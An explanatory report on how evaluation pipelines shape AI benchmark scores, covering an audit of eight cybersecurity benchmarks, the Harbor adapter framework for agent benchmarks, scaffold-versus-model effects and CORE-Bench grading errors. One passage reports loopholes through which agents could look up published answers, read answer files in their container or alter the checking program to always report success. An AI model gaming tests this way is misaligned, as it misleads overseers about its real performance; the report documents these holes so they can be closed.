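Some of the test questions may also have been in Qwen's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards, not random ones, helped on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains from random rewards to memorized answers and looks for the parts of the model that produce them. A common harness cannot correct for leaked questions, because it gives every model the same ones.

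Published scores can also agree well with re-tested ones. In September 2026, the developers of the *dQwen3.5* models re-tested rival diffusion models, which fill in a text's missing words in flexible order instead of writing from left to right. The median gap between the 18 new scores and the rivals' own figures was about two points. Twelve of the new scores were lower, five were higher and one was the same.

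Two scores differed much more. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval, although its developers had reported 57.9%. They had allowed some randomness in its answers and cleaned up the code with a separate program before testing it. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on another programming test, MBPP, where its developers had reported 75.9%. They had used a version with 378 problems and the re-test used one with 500, so at least part of that gap comes from the different sets of problems.

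A new model's apparent lead can depend on which baseline score is used. *dQwen3.5*'s 9B model scored 64.0% on HumanEval, 19.5 points ahead of Dream-7B's re-tested score but only 6.1 ahead of its published one. The developers used the same generation method for every diffusion model, which compares models under equal conditions. Hochlehnert's group was also consistent, but it tuned the settings for each model, which compares them at their best.

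### Extraction bugs, untuned baselines and chance

Extraction bugs probably explain little of the one-example result. Wang and colleagues had another AI model search the replies for a correct answer anywhere in the text. That check gave the untrained 1.5B model 35.8%, close to the normal scorer's 36.0%. The model had mostly failed to produce the right answer, often because it repeated itself until the end of its reply. A common harness applies the same extractor to every model, but a faulty extractor can still affect some models' scores more than others', as happened on MATH before Math-Verify.

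A common harness does not automatically make the comparison with an untuned baseline fair. Shao and colleagues had already used the same prompt and scorer before and after training. But training rewards a model for answering one particular prompt in a form the scorer can read, so the trained model is adapted to the pipeline and the untrained model is not. Researchers can reduce this advantage by tuning the prompt and settings separately for the baseline, preferably on questions outside the test.

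Differences in number format can also make comparisons unequal within a shared pipeline. Wang and colleagues' training software saved models at higher numerical precision than the original download. Saving the untrained 1.5B model this way raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%, and they used the lower figure as the baseline. The 3.6-point difference is small next to a gain of 37.6 points, but larger than many gains other researchers report. A harness would remove it only if it also controlled the format in which models are loaded.

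Chance affects scores in any harness. Fixing the seed and the hardware makes a score repeatable, even if it was lucky. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. More runs do not correct for luck in choosing which version of a model to report. Wang and colleagues saved the 1.5B model every 20 steps during up to 2,000 steps of training, and reported the version with the best average on the test questions. This gave the trained model up to 100 chances at a good score, compared with one for the baseline.

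## Eight cybersecurity benchmarks run through one harness

In September 2026, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute used a common harness to check eight cybersecurity benchmarks. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, they ran ten language models on the benchmarks' 23 tasks, which contain 48,662 questions in total. Some tasks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. In others, the model must rate the severity of a software vulnerability or use a report to identify the hacker group behind an attack.

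Two of the models were commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general open models, and four were open models with extra training in cybersecurity. The group tested each model with the benchmarks' original pipelines, as far as they could reconstruct them, and then with one harness of their own.

### A score as nested steps

Berriche and colleagues write the score S of a model m as a series of steps, each of which works on the result of the one inside it:

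```
S(m) = A( E( I( m, P( D ) ) ) )
```

D is the dataset of questions and correct answers. P turns the questions into prompts, and I runs the model on them to produce replies. E extracts and marks the answers, and A combines the marks into one score. If I produces an empty reply, no choice of E or A can recover the answer.

The harness fixes nine settings:

| Step | Settings |
|---|---|
| P, prompts | Prompt template, chat formatting |
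| I, running the model | Decoding (how the model picks tokens), maximum reply length, stop sequences (text that ends a reply) |
| E, extraction and marking | Extraction rule, scoring rule, treatment of unreadable answers in the denominator |
| A, averaging | How the marks are combined |

For eight benchmarks, that makes 72 settings. The documentation left out 36 of them and contradicted the released code on eight more. None of the benchmarks documented its stop sequences.

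The harness does not change D, so it also keeps any wrong answer keys. One question is about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key has 60 bytes, so a model that correctly answers 52 loses the point in both pipelines. To find such errors, the group flagged questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same "wrong" answer. An AI verifier with web search checked 998 of these and found 238 wrong keys. Because the group checked only suspicious questions, this proportion is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole.

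### A line break that ended the reply

RedSage-Bench is a test with 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the developers of RedSage, a cybersecurity model. In one version of its released code, the program stops a model's output at the first line break. This works for a model that replies with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first. It reached a line break before it gave an answer, so the program stored an empty reply, the scorer marked it wrong, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%.

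Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit so the model could finish, and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer. With all three changes, the score rose to 85.9%. Removing the stop sequence may not explain the whole gain, because the original 100-token limit could also have cut off the reasoning.

The fault did not affect the published scores. *RedSage* (2026) compared the probabilities of the four letters, so there was no written reply to cut off. It also turned off reasoning in models where it was optional. The audit nearly reproduced the published results with the same method. For the model Primus-Merged, the equally weighted average across the five tasks was 73.9% in the paper and 73.8% in the audit.

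### Exact and prefix matching

The same code grades each written reply in three ways, and the developers did not choose one as the official score. Exact matching requires the whole reply to be the correct letter, prefix matching requires only that the reply begin with that letter, and the third rule searches the reply for a letter.

Suppose the correct answer is B and the model writes "B. This limits what an attacker can reach." Exact matching compares the whole sentence with "B" and marks it wrong, while prefix matching marks it right. Primus-Merged usually answered like this, so the same stored replies scored 0.3% under one rule and 80.0% under the other:

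| Model | Exact | Prefix | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Under exact matching, even the RedSage developers' own model would have scored only 10.8%. GPT-OSS scored at most 25.5%, about what guessing would give, even under a more lenient rule. It reached 84.7% only when the common harness reran it with other settings.

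### Answers missing from the denominator

Some benchmarks leave unreadable answers out of the denominator, which can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Model | Questions | Readable answers | Correct answers | Correct ÷ readable | Correct ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| Q | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 4.5% |

Model Q looks 20 points better under the first rule and is 65.5 points worse under the second.

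*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a model reads about a vulnerability and names the type of weakness that caused it. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The released scoring rule divides by the number of readable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%, while the next model scored 78.0%. Dividing by all the questions gives Gemma-4 a score of 0.2%.

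Both numbers are weak evidence of what Gemma-4 knows, because many of its replies were strings of repeated numbers, which suggests something went wrong before scoring. Correcting the denominator removed the false success, but only new replies could show what the model could do. In the common harness, it scored 70.9%.

AthenaBench, a later benchmark, also had a scorer that dropped unreadable answers. On its severity test, Berriche and colleagues found the 85.4-point fall mentioned earlier and a median fall of 55.9 points.

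### Partial credit for a related attacker

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) extends CTIBench with newer data and revised scoring. Both benchmarks test whether a model can identify the group behind an attack. In one CTIBench case, the correct answer was SideCopy and Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe. CTIBench's strict rule marks this wrong, while its lenient rule gives credit because the groups are related. AthenaBench accepts only the correct group.

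On CTIBench, Llama-3.3 got 22 of 50 questions right (44%) under the strict rule and 35 (70%) under the lenient one. On AthenaBench it scored 0%. The two tasks also ranked the ten models quite differently. The audit reports a Kendall's τ-b of 0.24 between the two rankings, where 1 means they agree on every pair of models, 0 means they show no overall agreement and −1 means they are reversed.

Berriche and colleagues blame such disagreements largely on incompatible scoring rules. Partial credit raised the CTIBench results by 6 to 30 points, which makes the scores hard to compare, but it hardly changed the order of the models, with only Gemma-4 falling behind others because of it. The published scores give a τ-b of about 0.20 with partial credit and 0.13 without it, so removing it would not have brought the rankings closer together.

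The questions probably matter more. CTIBench has 50 cases of this kind, and AthenaBench has 100 different ones. Llama-3.3 scored 38% on one and 18% on the other, even when the common harness applied the same strict rule to both.

### Why re-scoring isolates a fault and re-generation does not

Comparing exact with prefix matching, and comparing the two denominators, involved only re-scoring. E changed while everything inside it in the formula stayed fixed, so the new scoring rule caused the whole difference in each case.

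Changing P or I requires re-generation, which means running the model again to get new replies. E then works on different text, so the change in score depends on how the extraction rule handles the new replies.

The paper for CyberMetric, another of the benchmarks, specifies some randomness in how the model picks tokens, but the released code doesn't set any, so the model defaulted to always picking the most likely token. With that default, Primus-Merged often continued the instructions instead of answering. With the randomness specified in the paper, it more often wrote its answer in the required form, and its score rose from 17.2% to 57.2%.

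Of the 500 questions, 237 changed from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong, so 274 changed in total and the net gain was 200. The group ran each set-up once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Chance does not affect re-scoring, because a fixed rule always gives the same text the same mark.

The group measured five of the 15 faults by re-scoring and four by re-generation. For some of the others, they could only estimate the effect by comparing an affected model with the other models. For example, CyberMetric's prompt asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 often copied the X, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions.

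Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, 90.9 points below the median of the unaffected models. Treating that gap as the fault's effect assumes that Foundation-Sec would otherwise have scored at the median. It scored 85.2% in the common harness, a gain of 84.2 points, but the harness also changed other settings, so the fault may not account for the whole gain.

### Large effects on a few models

These are the 15 failure modes, meaning recurring problems that can change a score although the model stays the same:

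| Step | Problem | Affected | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Questions mostly test recall, or mostly analysis | 5 of 8 benchmarks | Over 95% of questions | – |
| D | Wrong answer keys | 7 of 8 benchmarks | 23.8% of checked questions | – |
| P | Models copy or stumble over a placeholder | 4 of 10 models | 90.9 pp | 81.3 pp |
| P | Instructions conflict with the question, so models choose too few options | 8 of 10 models | 33.0% of replies | 26.2% of replies |
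| P | Model does not follow the template | 1 of 10 models | 48 pp | – |
| I | Stop sequence ends the reply too early | 1 of 10 models | 85.9 pp | – |
| I | Reply limit is below the provider's minimum | 1 of 10 models | 81 pp | – |
| I | Paper and code use different decoding | 1 of 10 models | 40 pp | – |
| E | Extraction rules disagree | 8 of 10 models | 79.7 pp | 1.3 pp |
| E | Unreadable answers are left out | 3 benchmarks | 99.8 pp | – |
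| E | A high score is good on one test and bad on another | 10 of 10 models | 5 ranks | 1 rank |
| E | Score depends on the style of prompt | 10 of 10 models | 40 pp | 7 pp |
| A | Letter probabilities and written answers disagree | 8 of 10 models | 40.9 pp | 2.8 pp |
| A | Similar tasks give credit differently | 10 of 10 models | 70 pp | 33.5 pp |
| A | Scores with different denominators are compared | 2 of 8 benchmarks | 90.5 pp | – |

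Many of the largest effects come from one or two models whose replies the code handled poorly. Switching from exact to prefix matching added 79.7 points to Primus-Merged's score but nothing to the scores of four other models, so the median change was 1.3 points. The decoding change in CyberMetric shifted Primus-Merged's score by 40 points, while the median change across all ten models was about 2.

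Two of the high medians need some caution. The 81.3-point median for the placeholder covers only the four affected models. The 33.5-point median for credit rules comes from comparing the two attacker tasks, which also differ in their questions.

### How the rankings changed

In the common harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Moves that large occurred in 35 of the 80 model-benchmark pairs. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark.

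The rankings changed most on MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, where all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places. Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement between rankings, was −0.47 between the old and new rankings, so models that had ranked high before tended to rank low afterwards. It was 0.03 on SecEval and ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

The group drew 5,000 random samples from the question results and ranked the models again each time to test whether the choice of questions could explain these moves. All 35 large moves kept their direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. This test does not account for the chance that a model would have answered the same questions differently on another run.

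The released code would not always produce the "original" rankings. SecEval's code limits replies to five tokens, but GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The code then graded the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because some messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%.

The published rank changes for SecEval are consistent only with an original score of 81.4% for GPT-5.4. If that score were 0.3%, GPT-5.4 would have moved from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The RedSage-Bench rank comparison likewise starts from scores obtained without the faulty stop sequence.

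For other benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues had to write missing parts of the original pipeline. SecBench's developers had released neither a prompt nor an extractor. SECURE had no extractor either, so the group wrote one that took the first option letter in a reply. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before answering, so the extractor recorded A. The resulting 48-point gap shows how much a score can depend on an unspecified rule, but it is not evidence of a bug in SECURE's code.

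### One judge for every answer

The common harness uses GPT-5.4 to extract and mark the answers. This judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and returns the answer it found and a verdict. It can recognize that "B. This limits access" means B, or that APT28 and Fancy Bear are the same group. But a systematic mistake by the judge could affect every benchmark, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested.

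To check the judge, people reviewed 80 randomly chosen verdicts and agreed with all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then regraded the nine other models' stored replies on 22 of the 23 tasks. It gave the same verdict in 99.6% of 437,508 cases, and the models' ranking barely changed. GPT-5.4 gave itself a score only 0.22 points higher than Claude gave it.

About 85% of the judge's work was marking multiple-choice answers, which makes high overall agreement easier to reach. The group therefore also looked at harder cases, in which the judge had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple extraction program. Two people reviewed 120 of these and found the judge right in 113, or 94.2%.

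The checks also revealed a fault in the new harness. On SECURE's true-or-false questions, the judge's instructions mixed up true-or-false answers with option letters. The group fixed this before calculating the scores.

Some risk of error remains because Claude did not re-mark the attacker task in CTIBench, where a judge decides whether two names refer to the same group. The two judges could also make the same mistake, as the AI-written programs did.

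GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, and it also checked the suspicious answer keys. A factual error could lead it to answer a question incorrectly and then reject the correct key. Human reviewers checked 50 of its decisions on keys and confirmed 46.

### Settings with several defensible values

The harness has to choose one value for each setting, even where others would be reasonable. Berriche and colleagues list four such choices and how much they matter:

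| Choice in the harness | Alternative | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge extracts the answer | Use each benchmark's own extraction rule | Up to 79.7 pp between RedSage-Bench's own rules |
| Unreadable answers count as wrong | Leave them out | 0.2% or 100.0% for Gemma-4 on one CTIBench task |
| Only the correct attacker gets credit | Give credit for related groups | Up to 30 pp within CTIBench |
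| The model writes its answer | Compare the probabilities of the letters | Up to 40.9 pp on RedSage-Bench |

The scoring method can favour either kind of model. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters and 45.7% when it extracted a written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively. A harness that applied the same method to both models would therefore rank Gemma-4 higher using letter probabilities and Qwen3.6 higher using written answers.

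The group also chose to make the judge lenient about format, because it reviewed the eight benchmarks and concluded that none was meant to test whether a model follows a format. But if a security tool passes a model's answer directly to another program, a correct answer in the wrong format could still be useless.

For these reasons, Berriche and colleagues describe their harness as a tool for finding problems rather than a universally correct evaluator. They did not test whether their results apply outside cybersecurity, but there is some evidence that pipelines matter as much elsewhere. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that changing the prompt moved scores on science and general-knowledge tests by 5 to 9 points. On the materials science test MatSciBench, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% when it could not use tools.

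## A common task format for agents: Harbor and its adapters

In the cybersecurity harness, a model received a question and returned text. An agent works in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, so a benchmark for agents also has to supply an environment to work in. One benchmark needs a computer with old versions of certain programs, another a simulated hospital database, and another access to the live web. Benchmarks also differ in the tools and time they give the agent, and in the program that checks the result.

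Connecting an agent to a benchmark therefore usually takes custom code. With m benchmarks and n agents, developers may need m × n connections. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce this number using Harbor, a software library first developed for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. Each benchmark gets one adapter that translates its tasks into Harbor's format, and each agent gets one connection to Harbor. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks this way takes 80 + 22 = 102 pieces of code instead of 80 × 22 = 1,760.

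### A spreadsheet task in four parts

Every Harbor task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. SpreadsheetBench, for example, has 400 tasks based on questions from Excel forums. Suppose one user wants column D of a workbook to show each customer's total orders. This invented task would look like this in Harbor:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Fill cells D2 to D40 with each customer's total and save the workbook |
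| Environment | A container (an isolated computer system) with the workbook and the necessary software |
| Tests | A program that recalculates the workbook and compares D2 to D40 with a correct copy |
| Solution | A script that produces the correct workbook, to prove that the task is possible |

The SpreadsheetBench adapter, like the adapters for quantum compilers, involves decisions that can affect a score. The benchmark originally recalculated workbooks with software that runs only on Windows. The adapter uses the free program LibreOffice instead, and its developers also made 11 corrections to the scoring code.

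Harbor also includes benchmarks that their makers never meant for agents. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic and arithmetic puzzles, a model normally answers straight away. In Harbor, an agent can solve the same puzzles by writing a program, which raises scores substantially and changes what the benchmark measures.

### Parity experiments

Shi and colleagues check each adapter with a parity experiment, in which they run the same agent on the original benchmark and on the Harbor version. They keep the model, tools, prompt template, run settings and the way the model picks tokens the same on both sides. Getting the same agent onto both sides takes a different amount of work depending on the benchmark:

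| Original benchmark | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an agent that Harbor supports | Match the versions and settings | SWE-bench Verified, 500 bugs from real software projects |
| Has no agent | Add a Harbor-supported agent to a copy of the original code | GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions |
| Has its own special agent | Rebuild that agent in Harbor | GAIA2, tasks in simulated apps |

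By default, they run each side three times and report the mean and its standard error, which is the standard deviation across the runs divided by the square root of their number. An adapter passes if the gap between the two means is consistent with the standard errors. Shi and colleagues give no exact cut-off, but a reader can divide each gap by its own standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²):

| Benchmark | Original score, % | Harbor score, % | Gap, pp | Gap ÷ standard error |
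|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 36.0 ± 0.8 | 35.8 ± 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Frontier-CS (algorithm design) | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| LAB-Bench (biology figures) | 40.0 ± 0.2 | 41.1 ± 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.3 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
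| SWE-smith (artificial software bugs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The published tables mark no adapter as a failure, because developers debug failing adapters and rerun the experiments. SWE-bench Verified has the worst match relative to its standard error. But its original score probably comes from a public leaderboard, which would explain its standard error of zero, so the real uncertainty is larger. With more than 50 comparisons in the tables, a few gaps of about two standard errors would be normal even if every adapter were perfect.

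Frontier-CS passes despite a gap of 15.5 points because the experiment used only 10 of its 172 tasks and the scores varied widely between runs. The match on SWE-smith is even weaker evidence that the two versions are equivalent. The experiment used an old, weak model that solved none of the 100 tasks in either version, so a Harbor version that rejected every solution would have matched just as well.

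SWT-Bench asks agents to write tests that expose a bug. Its developers had not released the code for running an agent, so the researchers ran the agent only in Harbor and gave its output to both scoring programs, which each reported 20.55%. Re-scoring the same output prevents random variation between runs from hiding a difference between the scorers, but it doesn't check the prompts or the environment.

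### Faults in the original benchmarks

Adapter developers also run each benchmark's own solutions through its tests. Every solution should pass, and the developers have to explain any that does not. This check revealed faults that had nothing to do with Harbor:

| Benchmark | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | The grader rejects a correct change if the file does not end with a line break | Contributed to 15 invalid solutions among 731 tasks |
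| SWT-Bench | A text-search rule fails to find the relevant tests | Correct solutions to nine tasks score zero |
| DA-Code (data analysis) | The scoring script contains several errors | It needed 11 corrections before the correct outputs got full marks |
| GSO (making code faster) | Run times vary | 13 of 102 reference solutions fail |
| WideSearch (web research) | A conversion step deletes a symbol from some correct answers | The highest possible score is 99.96% |

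The consequences range from negligible to serious. WideSearch's missing symbol hardly matters, but an agent that solves one of the nine affected SWT-Bench tasks gets no credit for it.

This check finds tests that are too strict, but not tests that an agent can cheat. Shi and colleagues found benchmarks where an agent with internet access could look up the published answer. In others, the container held a file with the answers, or the agent could change the checking program to always report success. The reference solutions still pass, and the inflated scores look plausible. Reviewers now accept an adapter only after its developers close these loopholes.

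The researchers found many broken tasks only when they looked at the ones the best agents could not solve. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models had solved in at most six of 18 runs. An AI auditor cut these to 307, which 14 people then reviewed. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken rather than difficult. After further selection and repairs, the researchers published the remaining 82 tasks as a new benchmark, Harbor-Index.

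The one-third figure does not apply to agent benchmarks in general. Broken tasks are more common among unsolved tasks, because no agent can pass them by doing good work. On the other hand, the AI auditor had already removed many bad tasks before people started counting, which lowered the figure.

In one rejected SWE-Bench Pro task, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests. The other six required a data format that the instruction never mentioned. AA-LCR, a benchmark about long documents, rejected "30.4 percentage points" but accepted "0.304". Several of its answer keys were also wrong. In these cases, all 16 combinations of model and scaffold agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and a manual check confirmed their answer.

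### Faults that Harbor's adapters added

The reviewers also found a serious fault in Harbor's own code. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps, where events happen while the agent works. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, the checker waited for an event that the adapter never triggered. One agent ran for 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty notification lists. Every model failed these tasks, so they looked extremely difficult.

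GAIA2 had passed both of Harbor's checks. All 800 reference solutions worked, and in the parity experiment the original benchmark and the Harbor version both scored 6.0%. The adapter has one mode for GAIA2's own agent and another for general agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The parity experiment used GAIA2's own agent, so it probably never ran the code that failed. Even if it had used the other mode, a few more failures would have been hard to detect with a score as low as 6%.

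The adapter for MMAU, an audio benchmark, gives the agent a written transcript instead of the sound. An agent can't judge from a transcript who is speaking or how they feel, yet the benchmark grades its answers as if it had heard the recording. Here too the parity scores were identical, at 56.6%. MMAU originally had no agent, so the researchers had to add one to a copy of its code, and their rules allow small changes if they make them on both sides of the comparison. If they used transcripts on both sides, the experiment could not have detected the loss of the audio.

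Another probable fault appears in the published scores. ResearchCodeBench asks agents to write code from scientific papers. In the main evaluation, each model attempted every task three times with its maker's scaffold and three times with Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that works with any model. These are the scores of the GPT and Gemini models:

| Model | Maker's scaffold | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
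| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 42.1% | 0.2% |

Scores this close to zero suggest that Terminus-2 and the adapter do not work together, since the strongest model would still solve some tasks with a scaffold that was merely worse. The parity experiment for this benchmark used OpenAI's scaffold Codex, and the two scores matched closely, at 41.0% and 40.7%. Shi and colleagues found that ResearchCodeBench scores were the hardest to predict from those on the other benchmarks. They took this as a sign that it measures an unusual ability, but the failure with Terminus-2 may be a simpler explanation.

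Developers write 102 connections instead of 1,760, but as these cases show, something can still go wrong in any of the 1,760 combinations of agent and benchmark. A parity experiment usually covers one agent per benchmark, and most of the other combinations go unchecked until someone looks closely at a strange score.

### Should an adapter copy a bug?

An adapter passes a parity experiment by matching the original benchmark's scores, even when bugs make those scores wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and its checker rejects every correct solution to ten of them. An agent solves 60 tasks, including six of those ten, so the original benchmark reports 54%. An adapter that copies the bug also reports 54% and passes, while one that fixes the bug reports the correct 60% and fails.

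EleutherAI's harness had the same problem with the reading test DROP, because it closely followed the official code and inherited its fault. Two pipelines can produce matching scores even if both are wrong. If the scores differ, the adapter may have introduced a new bug or fixed an old one.

Changing a benchmark, even to repair it, means its scores are no longer comparable with published ones, and the adapter developer may misunderstand what the benchmark's makers intended. As a compromise, Harbor lets developers correct clear errors, such as those in DA-Code's scoring code, but they must record every change so that users can review it.

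It would be cleaner to reproduce the original benchmark with its bugs, then publish the repaired version as a separate benchmark. The parity experiment would then test only the translation, and comparing the two versions would show how much the repairs matter. Harbor-Index partly follows this approach, because the researchers repaired its tasks after translating them and gave the collection its own name. They also published the records of 793,698 runs, which outsiders can use to check individual verdicts.

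### Makers' scaffolds and a common one

A shared task format still leaves open which scaffold to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each make a scaffold for their own models, called Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. On Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues compared these with Terminus-2. They ran the other companies' models in Claude Code, so for those models neither scaffold came from the maker. The table gives the pass rates of the six highest-scoring models, with the number of tasks solved out of 82 in brackets:

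| Model | Company scaffold | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, 28.0% (23) | 19.5% (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 20.7% (17) | 15.9% (13) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI, 13.4% (11) | 11.0% (9) |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code, 8.5% (7) | 9.8% (8) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code, 6.1% (5) | 8.5% (7) |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code, 3.7% (3) | 6.1% (5) |

All three models that ran in their own maker's scaffold did better there. GLM 5.2 solved one more task with Terminus-2 than with Claude Code, but each combination ran only once, so the difference may be chance. Claude Code gave GLM 5.2 no visible advantage, although a full run cost $205, compared with $52 for Terminus-2.

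The scaffold also affects how far apart the models seem. GPT-5.5 solved 16 more tasks than GLM 5.2 when both used a company scaffold, but only eight more when both used Terminus-2. This is partly because Terminus-2 lets a model act only through typed commands and has no built-in tools for images or web search. Terminus-2 runs also timed out more often, 42% of the time compared with 26% for the company scaffolds on the same tasks.

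On individual benchmarks, the differences can be much larger and go in either direction. GPT-5.4 scored 73.1% on LAB-Bench's biology figures with Codex and 23.0% with Terminus-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.0% on USACO with its maker's scaffold and 93.3% with Terminus-2.

### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters about five times as much as the scaffold. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with Terminus-2 and its maker's scaffold, and fitted this equation to the scores:

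```
score = baseline + model effect + scaffold effect + benchmark effect + error
```

They then compared the gap between the best and worst model with the gap between the best and worst scaffold, on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
Models      0.235 − (−0.216)  =  0.451
Scaffolds   0.045 − (−0.042)  =  0.087
Ratio       0.451 ÷ 0.087     =  5.2
```

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. By "harness" they mean what this text calls a scaffold. They cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that changing only the scaffold could move scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. They also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from that benchmark, with three models and three scaffolds and two runs of each combination:

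| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold does not retry after an error or check the model's work. The improved one retries failed tool calls and shortens the text the model has to read, and the full one adds self-checks and can return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. Measured as variance, the scaffold's effect was 7.8 times as large as the model's.

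The two results differ mostly because the studies compared different things. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a public ranking and built three deliberately different scaffolds. Shi and colleagues included GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, which accounts for much of the range between models. If the comparison includes only each company's leading model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), the range shrinks from 0.451 to 0.106, only 1.2 times the scaffold range.

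The equation also assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every model and benchmark. Gains on one benchmark can therefore cancel losses on another, as with GPT-5.4 on LAB-Bench and Gemini on USACO. A scaffold's average effect can be small even if the scaffold often determines an individual score.

The smaller study also warrants caution. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals, out of nine possible, in the order of two models when the scaffold changes. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task in one of two runs. The large gains from better scaffolds are more convincing than these changes in rank.

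The model will probably matter most in a choice between a small model and a leading one, but when the top models on a leaderboard are a few points apart, the scaffold can easily determine their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to either use one stated scaffold for all models or test every model with several, with disclosure in both cases.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

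*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) presents a public ranking of agents tested under standardized conditions. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper. The agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. To compare models fairly, the leaderboard's team ran them all in the same scaffold, the team's own CORE-Agent.

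In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% this way. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. He also noticed errors in the grading, and after the team checked the answers by hand, the score rose to 95%, as Kapoor (2025) reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Scaffold and grading | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
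| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, manual grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

One grading error came from how the benchmark allowed for random variation. Its developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on the three results. If all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected correct answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. The team also removed a task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

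The errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new. Most answers marked wrong really were wrong, and few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the developers had not expected.

Claude Opus 4.1, however, did worse with the new scaffold, scoring 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The team had assumed that one scaffold would suit all models about equally well, but reconsidered after this result.

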